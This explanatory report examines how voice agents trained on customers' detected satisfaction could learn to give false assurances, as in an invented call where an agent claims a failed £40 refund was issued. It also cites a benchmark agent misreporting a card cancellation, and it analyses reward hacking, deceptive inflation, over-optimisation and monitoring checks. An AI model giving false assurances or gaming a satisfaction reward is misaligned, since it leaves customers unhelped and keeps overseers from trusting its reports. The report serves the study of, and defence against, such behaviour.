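# When voice agents are rewarded for customers sounding satisfied rather than being helped

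## How voice agents work, how calls are scored and how scores become rewards

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can act for the caller, for example by issuing a refund. Companies use voice agents to answer customer calls, and they also score the calls. Software estimates the customer's mood, customers give ratings in surveys, and some companies check whether the problem went away. Some of these scores affect how the agent behaves on later calls. This report is about what an agent learns when its score depends on how satisfied the customer sounds.

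In an invented example, a customer calls a shop about a kettle that arrived cracked and asks for her £40 back. The agent apologises, finds the order and sends a refund request to the shop's payment system, which returns an error. The agent then tells her, "That's all taken care of, you're all set." She thanks it, sounding relieved, and hangs up, although no refund has been issued.

The agent's last line is a false assurance, meaning that it tells a customer something is done when it is not. It is also a closure cue, meaning words or a tone that signal the matter is settled. Closure cues are normal and polite when the refund has gone through. False assurances do occur in tests. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank call in which an agent said it had cancelled one replacement card and ordered another, but the log showed the order and no cancellation.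 The benchmark did not examine how the agents were trained, so it can't show whether rewards contributed to the error.

### Inside the call

Most voice agents follow one of two designs. The older one, the cascade, chains three models. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model determines what to do and say, and speech synthesis voices the reply. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes the underlying loop. When a detector registers that the caller has stopped speaking, the service sends the language model its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new utterance, then streams the answer back as audio.

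The language model in a cascade never receives any sound (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026, *EVA-Bench*). "Thanks, bye" looks the same in a transcript whether the caller said it cheerfully or wearily.

The newer design is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. It answers faster and can keep the pitch, pace and hesitation that a transcript loses. There are also hybrids, such as a language model that takes in audio directly but leaves the speaking to a separate synthesiser. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, also describes GPT-Live, in which one model listens and talks at the same time while a separate backend does the reasoning and carries out actions. The guide tells developers to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions.

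A speech model can retain a speaker's tone of voice without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with cascades built on the same language models. Both speech models retained information about how people spoke but failed to use it, and the paper suggests that their training objectives are a more likely cause than their design. Newer commercial agents may well do better.

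But the software that scores a call need not share the agent's design. A company can run emotion detection on the recording afterwards and use the results to train a cascade, even though the cascade's language model never received the customer's tone of voice.

In either design the agent acts through tool calls, which are structured messages telling one of the company's systems what operation to perform and with what details, such as a refund of £40 on a particular order number. The system sends back a result, and the model then generates a reply, which may or may not mention that result. The bank agent in the benchmark by Meyer and colleagues has five tools, including ones for looking up a customer, freezing or cancelling a card, and requesting a replacement.

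The kettle customer can't hear any of this traffic. She hears a pause and then a sentence, and that sentence is her only evidence about the refund until she next checks her bank account.

### What a call can score

Detected affect is a software estimate of a person's emotion, drawn from the voice, the words or both. Voice-based estimates use features such as pitch, loudness and speed. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and in education, but according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the official guidelines leave emotion inferred from written text outside that ban. The ban stops a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger but not from tracking its customers' emotions, so an estimate of the kettle customer's relief can be used as a score.

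Sentiment is a narrower thing, a label for the tone of the customer's language, usually positive, neutral or negative. Contact-centre software computes it routinely, and the products differ in ways that matter for how an ending counts:

- Webex gives each completed call a score from −100 to +100, based on what the customer said, and gives more weight to utterances near the end. The feature needs live transcription.
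- Google Cloud's *Sentiment analysis* describes a score between −1 and 1 for every customer turn and for the whole conversation, where 0.5 or above counts as positive. Managers can view an average for each member of staff.
- AWS's *Search conversations analyzed by Contact Lens* describes a scale from −5 to +5 and a search for "sentiment shift", for example calls on which the customer began at −1 or below and finished at +1 or above.

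The kettle call would probably score well on all of these measures, especially the change in sentiment from start to finish. But the three guides describe tools for supervisors who review calls, and Google's is written around human staff. They show that sentiment scores are easy to get, but they aren't evidence that anyone trains a voice agent on them.

CSAT, the customer satisfaction score, is usually a rating from 1 to 5 that the customer gives after the contact. Companies report the average rating or the share of ratings that are 4 or 5. Only some customers answer the survey, and if it arrives as the call ends, the kettle customer gets it while she still believes her money is on its way.

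Resolution means that the customer's problem is actually solved. Someone or something has to judge whether it was, and the resolution score for the kettle call depends on the judge.

If the agent marks its own calls, it can record "refund issued" as easily as it told the customer so. A company may also infer from how the call went that the issue was resolved. Contact centres use the term containment, which Meyer and colleagues define as the share of calls that the automated system resolves without handing off to a human. If a company counts every call without a hand-off, it would include the kettle call. Vendors differ on what they count as resolved. If a survey asks the customer whether her issue is resolved, she will honestly answer yes.

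An automated grader is a program, often a language model, that marks the call against a list of questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Its advantage is that it can mark every call, whereas human reviewers typically check under 5 percent, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). A grader that reads only the transcript of the kettle call finds an apology, a confirmation and a grateful customer.

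Graders with access to the company's systems can also check what the agent did. Bogavelli and colleagues compare a fingerprint of the database after the call with a fingerprint of the correct end state, and fail the call if any change is missing or extra. Another grader checks that what the agent said agrees with the tool results and the company's rules. Either check would catch the missing £40. The database comparison requires someone to specify the correct end state beforehand, which is easy for a test scenario but much harder for a live call, because nobody knows the caller's problem until she rings.

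Recontact means that the same customer gets in touch again about the same problem within a set time. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the first call, and it costs businesses money. For example, Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, announced a team of 150 people in Newcastle to help handle repeat calls (Jackson, 2026, *Virgin Media O2 create new team in Newcastle*). Two weeks earlier, it had begun trialling a voice agent on routine broadband faults and was monitoring the agent's performance and customer feedback, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. Neither report links the trial to the new team.

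Under the recontact measure, a failed call still counts as a success if the customer gives up or gets back in touch after the window closes. With a seven-day window, for example, the kettle customer's first call counts as a success if she doesn't check her account until the tenth day.

Handle time, finally, is how long the contact takes, including any paperwork afterwards. Shorter is cheaper. The kettle call was short.

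### How a score changes what the agent does

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. A proxy affects callers only if it changes the agent's policy, which is its learned tendency to say or do particular things in each situation.

The most direct way to train a voice agent on call scores is reinforcement learning. The model tries out replies, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with higher rewards more likely. This raises the average reward over all the calls the model produces, but does not optimize for anything the reward leaves out.

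In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), for example, the system generates several replies at the same point in a conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each one. A reply scores +1 if the user's resulting emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. Training then compares the replies with one another. If four replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1, the first becomes more likely and the last becomes less likely.

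Other researchers place the reward elsewhere in the conversation. *RLVER* (2025) tracks a simulated user's emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. Its overall reward is the final value divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) simulates the next few turns after each reply and measures how much the user's state improves, since the effect of a good reply may be delayed.

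*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) is the closest to customer service. Its main reward is a satisfaction score that the simulated customer gives at the end, based on whether the issue is resolved and on the customer's final emotional state. A second reward scores each turn against service rules. All four experiments use simulated people, so they show that such a reward can be built, but not whether any company applies one to real callers.

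Real people cannot rate millions of practice conversations, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's approval, and use its prediction as the reward. They usually show people two replies and ask which is better. The reward model learns to score replies so that the predicted probability of people preferring the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. A call centre could similarly train a model on its surveys to predict CSAT from the transcript, then use it to estimate a rating for every customer who never gave one.

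A reward model is itself a proxy, and a policy can learn to produce replies that the model scores too highly. Raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. *RLVER* gives this risk as its reason for preferring a simulated user's emotion score to a learned reward model.

Many companies rent their language model from a supplier and never change its parameters, but they can still choose between versions of their agent. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns incoming calls to two versions, perhaps with different instructions or voices, and keeps whichever scores better. The test itself changes neither version. But if the company repeatedly writes and tests new variants of the winner, the agent that callers meet will drift towards whatever scores well.

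A release gate is a cruder filter that requires a new version to reach a minimum score before it takes live calls. OpenAI advises developers to run the same scenarios repeatedly, with expected outcomes written down, and to compare versions on task completion as well as on delays and interruptions. A company could also base its gate on average sentiment. A gate blocks versions below the minimum but treats all those above it the same, so it creates less pressure to raise the score than choosing the highest-scoring version does.

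Reinforcement learning trains the model, whether or not a reward model supplies the reward, while A/B tests and release gates only select among existing versions. Companies commonly combine selection with training by picking out their best-rated calls and training the next model to imitate them.

Some vendors charge for each call their agent resolves instead of for each minute it talks. The fee does not itself train or select agents, but it gives the vendor a reason to train or select them to meet the billing definition of "resolved". Human staff have long worked under a comparable incentive, since evaluation scores directly influence their pay and promotion, as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note.

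### Satisfied and helped

Whether a customer sounds satisfied is separate from whether they were helped, so a call can have four outcomes. "Helped" here means that the customer's problem was actually solved.

| | Helped | Not helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds satisfied** | The refund goes through and the customer thanks the agent. | The refund fails, the agent says it is done, and the customer thanks the agent. |
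| **Does not sound satisfied** | The refund goes through, but the customer is still cross about the kettle. | The refund fails, the agent says so, and the customer hangs up annoyed. |

This report is about the top right cell, where the customer sounds satisfied but has not got what she called for. Detected affect, sentiment and CSAT mainly separate calls by whether the customer sounds satisfied (the rows), while a check of the payment system separates them by whether she got what she called for (the columns). Resolution also separates calls by column when the judge can see what happened to the money, but it depends more on how the customer sounds when the judge has only the conversation.

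The two cells on the right also differ in what the customer knows. The annoyed customer knows she has no refund and can ring again or ask for a person, but the satisfied customer has no reason to do either.

A false assurance is the most obvious way into the top right cell, but an agent can also get there without saying anything untrue. It might sympathise so warmly that the customer drops the matter, or offer a £5 voucher that she accepts in place of the £40.

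## Theory: when a reward for sounding satisfied favours calls that do not help

Suppose a company trains its voice agent on a single reward, which is 1 if the caller sounds satisfied at the end of the call and 0 otherwise. Here are some invented numbers for the kettle call. A refund request succeeds 70 percent of the time. Callers sound satisfied 90 percent of the time when they hear that the refund went through, and 20 percent of the time when they hear that it failed.

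A truthful agent then earns an average of 0.69 per call (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). An agent that always announces success earns 0.90, even if it never sends a refund request.

| What the agent does | Average reward | Customers refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the refund and reports the result truthfully | 0.69 | 70% |
| Tries the refund and always announces success | 0.90 | 70% |
| Never tries and always announces success | 0.90 | none |

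Training on tone would push a truthful agent towards real help. If refunds succeed with probability p, such an agent earns 0.2 + 0.7p on average, so raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.07. But once the agent always announces success, its reward no longer depends on p, and it gains nothing by making refunds work. If the company also subtracts a little for long calls, the agent that never attempts the refund earns the most.

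All of this depends on the gap of 0.7 between the two satisfaction rates. An agent that breaks bad news well, perhaps by booking a callback from a person, might leave 60 percent of those callers satisfied, which would reduce the gap to 0.3.

### Hidden actions

The kettle customer never sees the payment system's error message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general form of this problem. In its setup, a policy is trained on a reward model as usual, but the people whose comparisons train the reward model see only part of each episode.

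Let s be everything that happens in an episode, and G(s) its true value. The rater sees only an observation of s, forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the episode at its expected value under that belief, G_obs(s). A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the episodes it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

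An episode can look better than it is (overestimation) or worse than it is (underestimation). For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The main theorem of Lang and colleagues follows from this. If a policy looks at least as good as the truly best one but is in fact worse, its J_obs − J must be larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation than the best policy, which they call deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which they call overjustification, or both. Overjustification means giving up something real in order to look good, as an agent would if it spent two minutes reading out reference numbers to prove it had done its job.

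In the refund example, let a refund be worth 1 and assume callers believe what they hear. The truthful agent has J = J_obs = 0.7. The agent that never tries has J = 0 and J_obs = 1, a clear case of deceptive inflation. The agent that tries and always announces success has J = 0.7 and J_obs = 1. Measured by J, it is no worse than the truthful agent, since the same customers get their money. But J leaves out the harm of the false assurance, which is that the customer stops chasing her £40.

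Lang and colleagues quantify the incentive to conceal failures with an example in which an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. A failed installation that the user can see counts as −5. A hidden failure counts as −(5 + r), where r is how much the user minds the hiding. If the log shows nothing, the user suspects a hidden failure with probability p and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which counts as 0. The user therefore values an empty log at −p(5 + r) on average, so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever p is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 5, the user has to suspect concealment more than half the time before showing the failure scores better. In small simulations, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold. But the rater was artificial, so the simulations confirm the algebra but do not measure how suspicious real callers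 are.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for voice agents. The first is that what the rater observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on the AI's actions. Lang and colleagues therefore set aside the case of an AI that manages your assets and falsely assures you they are growing. A voice agent that gives a caller a false assurance falls under the same exclusion. One could extend the model to cover it by counting the agent's words as part of the state, but the example would then need an assumption about how much callers trust those words.

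The second is that the rater doesn't know the policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the incentive would disappear. A caller who knew that this agent always announces success would ignore the announcement and correctly put the chance of a refund at 70 percent. Real callers know much less. The kettle customer calls once, about one kettle, and has no record of the agent's other calls, though the company does and could check it.

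A cleverer training method can't in general work out from tone alone whether customers were helped. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a result that can be translated to a company whose software offers two refund routes. Either route A pays out and route B silently drops requests, or the other way round, and callers sound the same in both cases. A learner that never checks an outcome can't tell which case it is in. In at least one of them, it has at least an even chance of learning a policy that refunds half the customers or fewer, although a perfect policy exists. The result no longer holds if any other signal differs between the two cases. Recontacts would probably differ, which is a reason to include them in training.

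### Foresight and hindsight

In the kettle call, the customer is wrong about something that has already happened, but she can also be wrong about the future. Suppose the refund does go through, but the agent tells her the money will arrive tomorrow when her bank takes ten days. A check of the payment log would find no problem, because the agent issued the refund it announced, but her good mood still depends on a mistaken expectation.

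Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the problem through two ways of valuing a conversation. Both start from the person's utility, which is the sum of what she gets at each step after the conversation ends, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the person does, and θ stands for her preferences. Nobody knows U when the call ends, so one has to estimate it.

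- The foresight value is the expected U when the state of the world comes from the person's own belief at the end of the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the expected U when the state comes from a model of the world that need not have read the conversation.

The conversation shapes what the person believes will happen, so the agent can raise the foresight value by changing that belief. After the failed refund, telling the kettle customer "you're all set" raises her foresight value from roughly 0 to roughly 1. The hindsight value doesn't rise, and it may fall, because Liang and colleagues still let the conversation affect what she does next, and a reassured customer doesn't ring back.

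A CSAT survey at the end of the call and an estimate of how relieved she sounds both measure something close to the foresight value. Neither depends on whether the £40 arrives. When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings, the ratings rose while true utility fell.

If the rater sees N steps of what followed, the part she can't see can change the comparison between two conversations by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step. With one step per day and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the unseen part can be up to 90 percent of the largest possible difference under immediate feedback (N = 0), 43 percent after a week, and about 4 percent after a month. These are worst-case bounds. For a refund, nearly everything depends on what the customer finds when she checks her account,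 so a rating taken the day before is little more useful than one taken as she hangs up.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a model can simulate the later outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but as long as its errors don't depend on what the agent said, the agent gains nothing by sounding optimistic. For a call centre, I would add the condition that the simulator needs data on whether the refund went through, or at least on how often such refunds fail. If it relies on what the agent said about the refund, the agent can again influence its own reward.

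### Paying for what is easy to measure

A false assurance takes the agent only a few words. Milder ways to make a caller sound satisfied, such as long sympathy or a £5 voucher, take up time that the agent could have spent on the refund. An older argument from economics fits these milder ways better.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its running example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so paying more for scores draws effort away from teaching those. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989, which is more like a voice agent giving a customer a false assurance.

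In their model the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and a second task that nobody can measure, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs and describes how strongly effort on the measured task crowds out effort on the other. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio is 0.8, the best rate is 0.2. If the ratio is 1, meaning complete crowding out, the best rate is zero. At either ratio, the best rate is negative if the unmeasured task is worth three times as much as the measured one, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

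They go further with the example of a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worth nothing without those, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Call-centre software reverses the situation, because it can measure the effect of courtesy on the customer's voice but doesn't measure whether the problem was fixed.

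The ratio is negative when work on one task makes the other easier, and the formula then gives a higher rate. For example, finding the order quickly calms the customer and makes the refund possible. On calls where customers are pleased mostly by competent work, a tone reward could improve resolution. The theory is therefore not a general case against tone rewards. Whether they help or hurt has to be measured, and probably varies with the kind of request.

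The argument carries over to voice agents only loosely. A language model has no wage and doesn't tire. On a call, sounding pleasant and solving the problem compete instead for time and the customer's patience. A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because people do some work without a bonus, until it stops being pleasant. The closest equivalent for a voice agent is to leave tone out of the reward and rely on whatever habits of finishing tasks its supplier has trained into it. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A company could do something similar by having the payment system, rather than the language model, produce the sentence that confirms a refund.

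### What a check has to cost

Suppose the company checks a share q of calls against its payment records and subtracts a penalty L from the reward whenever it finds a false assurance. After a failed refund, the agent's average reward is 0.2 if it tells the truth and 0.9 − qL if it gives a false assurance. Telling the truth therefore has the higher average reward when qL exceeds 0.7. If the company checks 5 percent of calls, L must exceed 14, which is the total reward from fourteen calls with perfectly satisfied customers.

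Weaker checks still have an effect, because they penalise an agent that never attempts the refund much more than one that tries first. The agent that never tries gives a false assurance on every call, so it earns 0.9 − qL. The agent that tries first gives one on only 30 percent of calls and earns 0.9 − 0.3qL. With 5 percent checks and a penalty of 10, these come to 0.40 and 0.75, while the truthful agent still earns 0.69. The company would therefore get an agent that attempts every refund but misreports the failures, and its resolution figures might look fine.

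A large penalty may also be hard to apply. If the company, or its training software, caps the penalty at 1, the company has to check more than 70 percent of calls. If it checks only 5 percent, an agent that misreports every failed refund gets caught on only 1.5 percent of its calls, so training needs many calls before the penalty shows up reliably in the averages.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the condition. In its design, a second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what the agent did and criticises it, and a fixed verifier decides whether the criticism is valid. Honest behaviour is the only stable result if, for every deceptive policy, the expected penalty from confirmed criticisms exceeds what the policy gains from errors in the evaluation. For the agent that tries and always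 announces success, the gain is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21 and the expected penalty is 0.3qL, so qL must again exceed 0.7.

The guarantee also holds when the verifier makes mistakes, provided that the verifier's average error on each record stays below half of what it awards for a correct criticism, and that the remaining penalty is still large enough. Meeting this standard on every record is demanding. A payment log can do so for refunds, but it is harder to see what would do so for a complaint about a rude engineer.

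Checks can also correct the reward instead of punishing the agent. Wang fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Training on the reward model alone cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. Verifying 5 percent of the answers and using the results to correct the reward raised accuracy to 0.98, the same as when all the answers were verified.

The correction scales up the errors that the checks find, and it doesn't require anyone to choose L. In a standard form of the method, suppose that tone predicts a value of 0.9 for a call and no refund was issued. If nobody checks the call, its reward stays at 0.9. If someone does, the reward becomes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.05 = −17.1. Averaged over the 95 percent chance of no check and the 5 percent chance of a check, the reward is exactly 0, the true value.

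Arithmetic answers are far easier to verify than most customer problems, so a call centre shouldn't expect 0.98. If the company counts only a refund as success, a failed refund earns the agent 0 whether or not it admits the failure. That removes the reward for false assurances but doesn't reward telling the truth, so the company would have to make an accurate report part of the outcome.

### Over-optimisation

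The refund calculations compare finished policies but don't show how far training will move an agent towards the one with the highest reward. The classic measurements of this are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used the GPT-3 models of the time.

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

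They measured distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of replies has changed. The gold score followed simple curves:

- d × (α − βd) when the system generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest;
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000. Larger proxies with more training data performed better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That should worry a company that plans to train a CSAT predictor on a few hundred surveys, though a survey rating isn't the same as a comparison.

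Simple noise can't explain the fall in the true value. If a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any apparent gain is real and the true value never falls. The same would hold for a tone detector whose only fault was that it sometimes misheard people. Optimisation does damage only if some way of raising the proxy also lowers the true value, such as giving a customer a false assurance.

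*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for one known exploit, longer replies, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. By analogy, a company that bans the phrase "you're all set" should expect the agent to use other phrases with the same effect.

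But over-optimisation and the refund problem are different. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and simulated human approval. In the refund example, the customer's approval is itself mistaken. A flawless CSAT predictor would still favour the false assurance, because the customer would give that call a 5. A voice agent trained on predicted satisfaction can have both problems, and a better predictor fixes only over-optimisation.

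### Where the argument weakens

Light training offers some protection. A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and in Gao and colleagues' runs this had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original behaviour, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A company that runs one A/B test between two scripts applies very little pressure, so its agent will mostly keep the habits it started with, but the pressure from repeated tests adds up.

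A false assurance can score better than the truth even when most callers discover it before they hang up. Suppose a share v of callers do, and none of them sound satisfied. The false assurance then scores 0.9 × (1 − v) against 0.2 for the truth, so it scores higher until v passes 78 percent. An angry caller can't pull the tone score below zero, so callers' annoyance can't supply a penalty like the 14 above. For some requests, though, nearly everyone can check. A customer who asks for a password reset will try the new password while the agent is on the line, whereas a refund takes days to show up. If the theory is right, tone-trained agents should go wrong more often on refunds, cancellations and promised callbacks than on resets and reboots. A company with good records could test that.

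Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the agent actually produces. If the agent never gives a false assurance in training, the extra reward for doing so has no effect. Suppose it gives a false assurance after one in 10,000 failed refunds, and training compares four replies at a time. About 40 in every 100,000 comparisons would then include a false assurance. Each time, it would probably score best of the four, and training would make false assurances a little more common. They might never appear in a short training run, but they almost certainly would if training went on long enough.

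The reply doesn't have to start as a deliberate lie either. An agent can easily misread a tool result such as "request queued" as "done". Such errors occur in tests, as when the simulated bank agent announced a card cancellation that was missing from its log. A reward based on tone would not correct them.

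## Systems trained on users' detected emotions

Researchers have used emotion as a reward for conversational systems since at least 2008, mostly with simulated users. There is no public evidence that any company trains a call-handling agent on its callers' detected emotions. The nearest thing is a marketing claim from Hume AI, which sells voice software. Companies rarely publish their training rewards, so some may train agents this way without saying so.

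### Early dialogue systems

Worgan and Moore were working at the University of Sheffield on a "companion", a program meant to chat with one person over a long period. A program that takes pizza orders can be rewarded for each completed order, but a companion's conversations have no such end point. In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning for Open Dialogue Systems through Speech Stress Detection* (2008), they therefore proposed rewarding the companion for keeping its user in a positive emotional state.

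Worgan and Moore tested the idea on an artificial user whose mood ran from −1 (upset) to 1 (happy). The user expressed its mood by playing a recording of acted German speech. A neural network judged from the pitch whether the speaker was stressed or happy, and the agent chose a reply. Within 800 steps the agent had learned which replies kept the mood above zero. Worgan and Moore describe the agent's task as learning to "manipulate the user into a positive emotional state". The artificial user had no problem to solve, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would neglect a user's problem.

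In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained spoken dialogue systems on a real task, finding things such as restaurants, hotels and laptops (*Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*). The reward was an estimate of "interaction quality", a rating from 1 to 5 that experts give to recorded calls because callers' own ratings vary so much. The estimator learned from 200 rated calls to a bus information line and used 16 measurements, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and the number of repeated questions. It didn't analyse emotion in the caller's voice, and it had no information about what the caller wanted.

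A call with T turns and an estimated quality of q earned 5(q − 1) − T. The comparison systems earned 20 − T if they found what the caller wanted and −T if they didn't. Each system practised on 1,000 simulated calls, with different rates of speech recognition errors. Across 18 combinations of topic and error rate, the quality reward always raised estimated quality. Task success was usually similar, but it was significantly lower in four combinations and significantly higher in none. The largest drop was for hotels in Cambridge:

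| Recognition errors | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| 15% | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| 30% | 62% | 55% | 2.13 | 2.72 |

The drop at 15 percent errors is statistically significant, but the one at 30 percent is not. Ultes and colleagues suggest that the estimator transfers less well to topics unlike buses, and that a noisy line forces a system to concentrate on success. The quality reward led to fewer repeated questions, which may also explain the drop, since a system that has misheard a caller often needs to ask again. They didn't test this explanation.

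They also trained systems on live calls from paid callers who were looking for restaurants in Cambridge. The quality reward produced the same success rate as the success reward, and callers were slightly more satisfied. A third reward, the callers' own satisfaction ratings, did about as well. Using those ratings as a reward is close to training a voice agent on CSAT, so the result is evidence that such a reward doesn't always go wrong. However, the system could only choose from a small fixed set of actions, such as asking, confirming and informing, so it couldn't announce a booking it hadn't made.

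The estimator was also weaker than it had looked. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, pointed out that the usual test let parts of the same call appear in both the training and the test data. When the old method was tested on entirely new calls, its score fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The score is the share of correct labels, averaged over the five ratings, so guessing would score 0.2. A new estimator scored 0.54, and systems trained on it had higher estimated satisfaction and similar task success, and were more resistant to noise. Some of the losses in 2017 may therefore have come from a poor estimator.

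### Adding emotion to a task reward

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) used sentiment as an immediate reward, on top of a reward for finishing the task. The system had to ask a simulated user for a starting point, a destination and a time, then look up the bus. The task reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each extra turn.

Shi and Yu kept the rewards for success and failure but changed the −1. When a turn resembled one in their recordings of real calls and showed signs of the caller's mood, it earned

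−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

where each P is the probability that a sentiment detector gave to that label. In turns without a match, a repeated question cost 2.5 points. In the best version, an interruption by the user cost one more. Task success rose from 92.4 to 94.3 percent, and the dialogues became shorter.

This is a good result, but the reward was very different from one for making callers sound happy. The detector could use the caller's voice, but in the simulation it relied only on events such as interruptions and repeated questions. The researchers had labelled 517 turns from real calls to train it, and only 10 were positive. In practice the reward was mostly a penalty for annoying people. If callers had been delighted more often, the formula could have given the system up to 10 points a turn for keeping them talking.

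"Success" also meant only that the system had completed the lookup, whatever it found. In one sample dialogue, the system earns its 20 points by truthfully telling the user that no bus matches the request.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* follows the same approach with a language model. It combines the emotion score for each reply with a longer-term reward for task success, and reports gains in both. A related paper, *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024), tested emotional systems with real people in two comparisons. The emotional version had a higher success rate in both, by about 12 and 7.5 percentage points, and users' sentiment was also better. But the systems in the second comparison didn't use reinforcement learning, so an emotional reward can't explain their gain. Recognising the user's emotion and wording replies to suit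 it may help even without such a reward.

Emotion can also be the whole reward, if it follows the outcome. *NARLE* (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) studied a Microsoft assistant that schedules meetings by email and has to recognise whether an email asks it to change a meeting, cancel one or do neither. The assistant acted, the user replied, and the emotion in the reply earned it +1, 0 or −1. Its accuracy improved even when only 15 percent of users showed any emotion. When a third of those signals were also wrong, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

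The researchers had inserted the emotional remarks into the emails themselves, and apart from the deliberate errors, the simulated feedback matched whether the assistant was right. In the kettle call, the customer's feedback doesn't match whether the agent is right, because she reacts to what it tells her about the refund. Customers of any call centre would have feelings about things other than the assistant, and *NARLE* does filter out emotion that isn't directed at the assistant's actions. Without such a filter, an agent could lose reward because the kettle arrived cracked.

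### RLVER

The most detailed experiment with emotion as the only measure of success is *RLVER*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its reward is the simulated user's final emotion score. The simulator is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and it works as follows:

1. It receives a character with a personality, a troubling situation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. It may hint at the intention but not state it.
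2. After each reply from the model in training, it writes down what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, and how the character feels about it.
3. It raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points.
4. It writes the character's next line to suit the new score. At 100, the character can thank the model and say goodbye. Below 10, the character breaks off the conversation.

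A conversation that reaches 100 earns the full reward, so the model gets top marks for bringing about a grateful goodbye.

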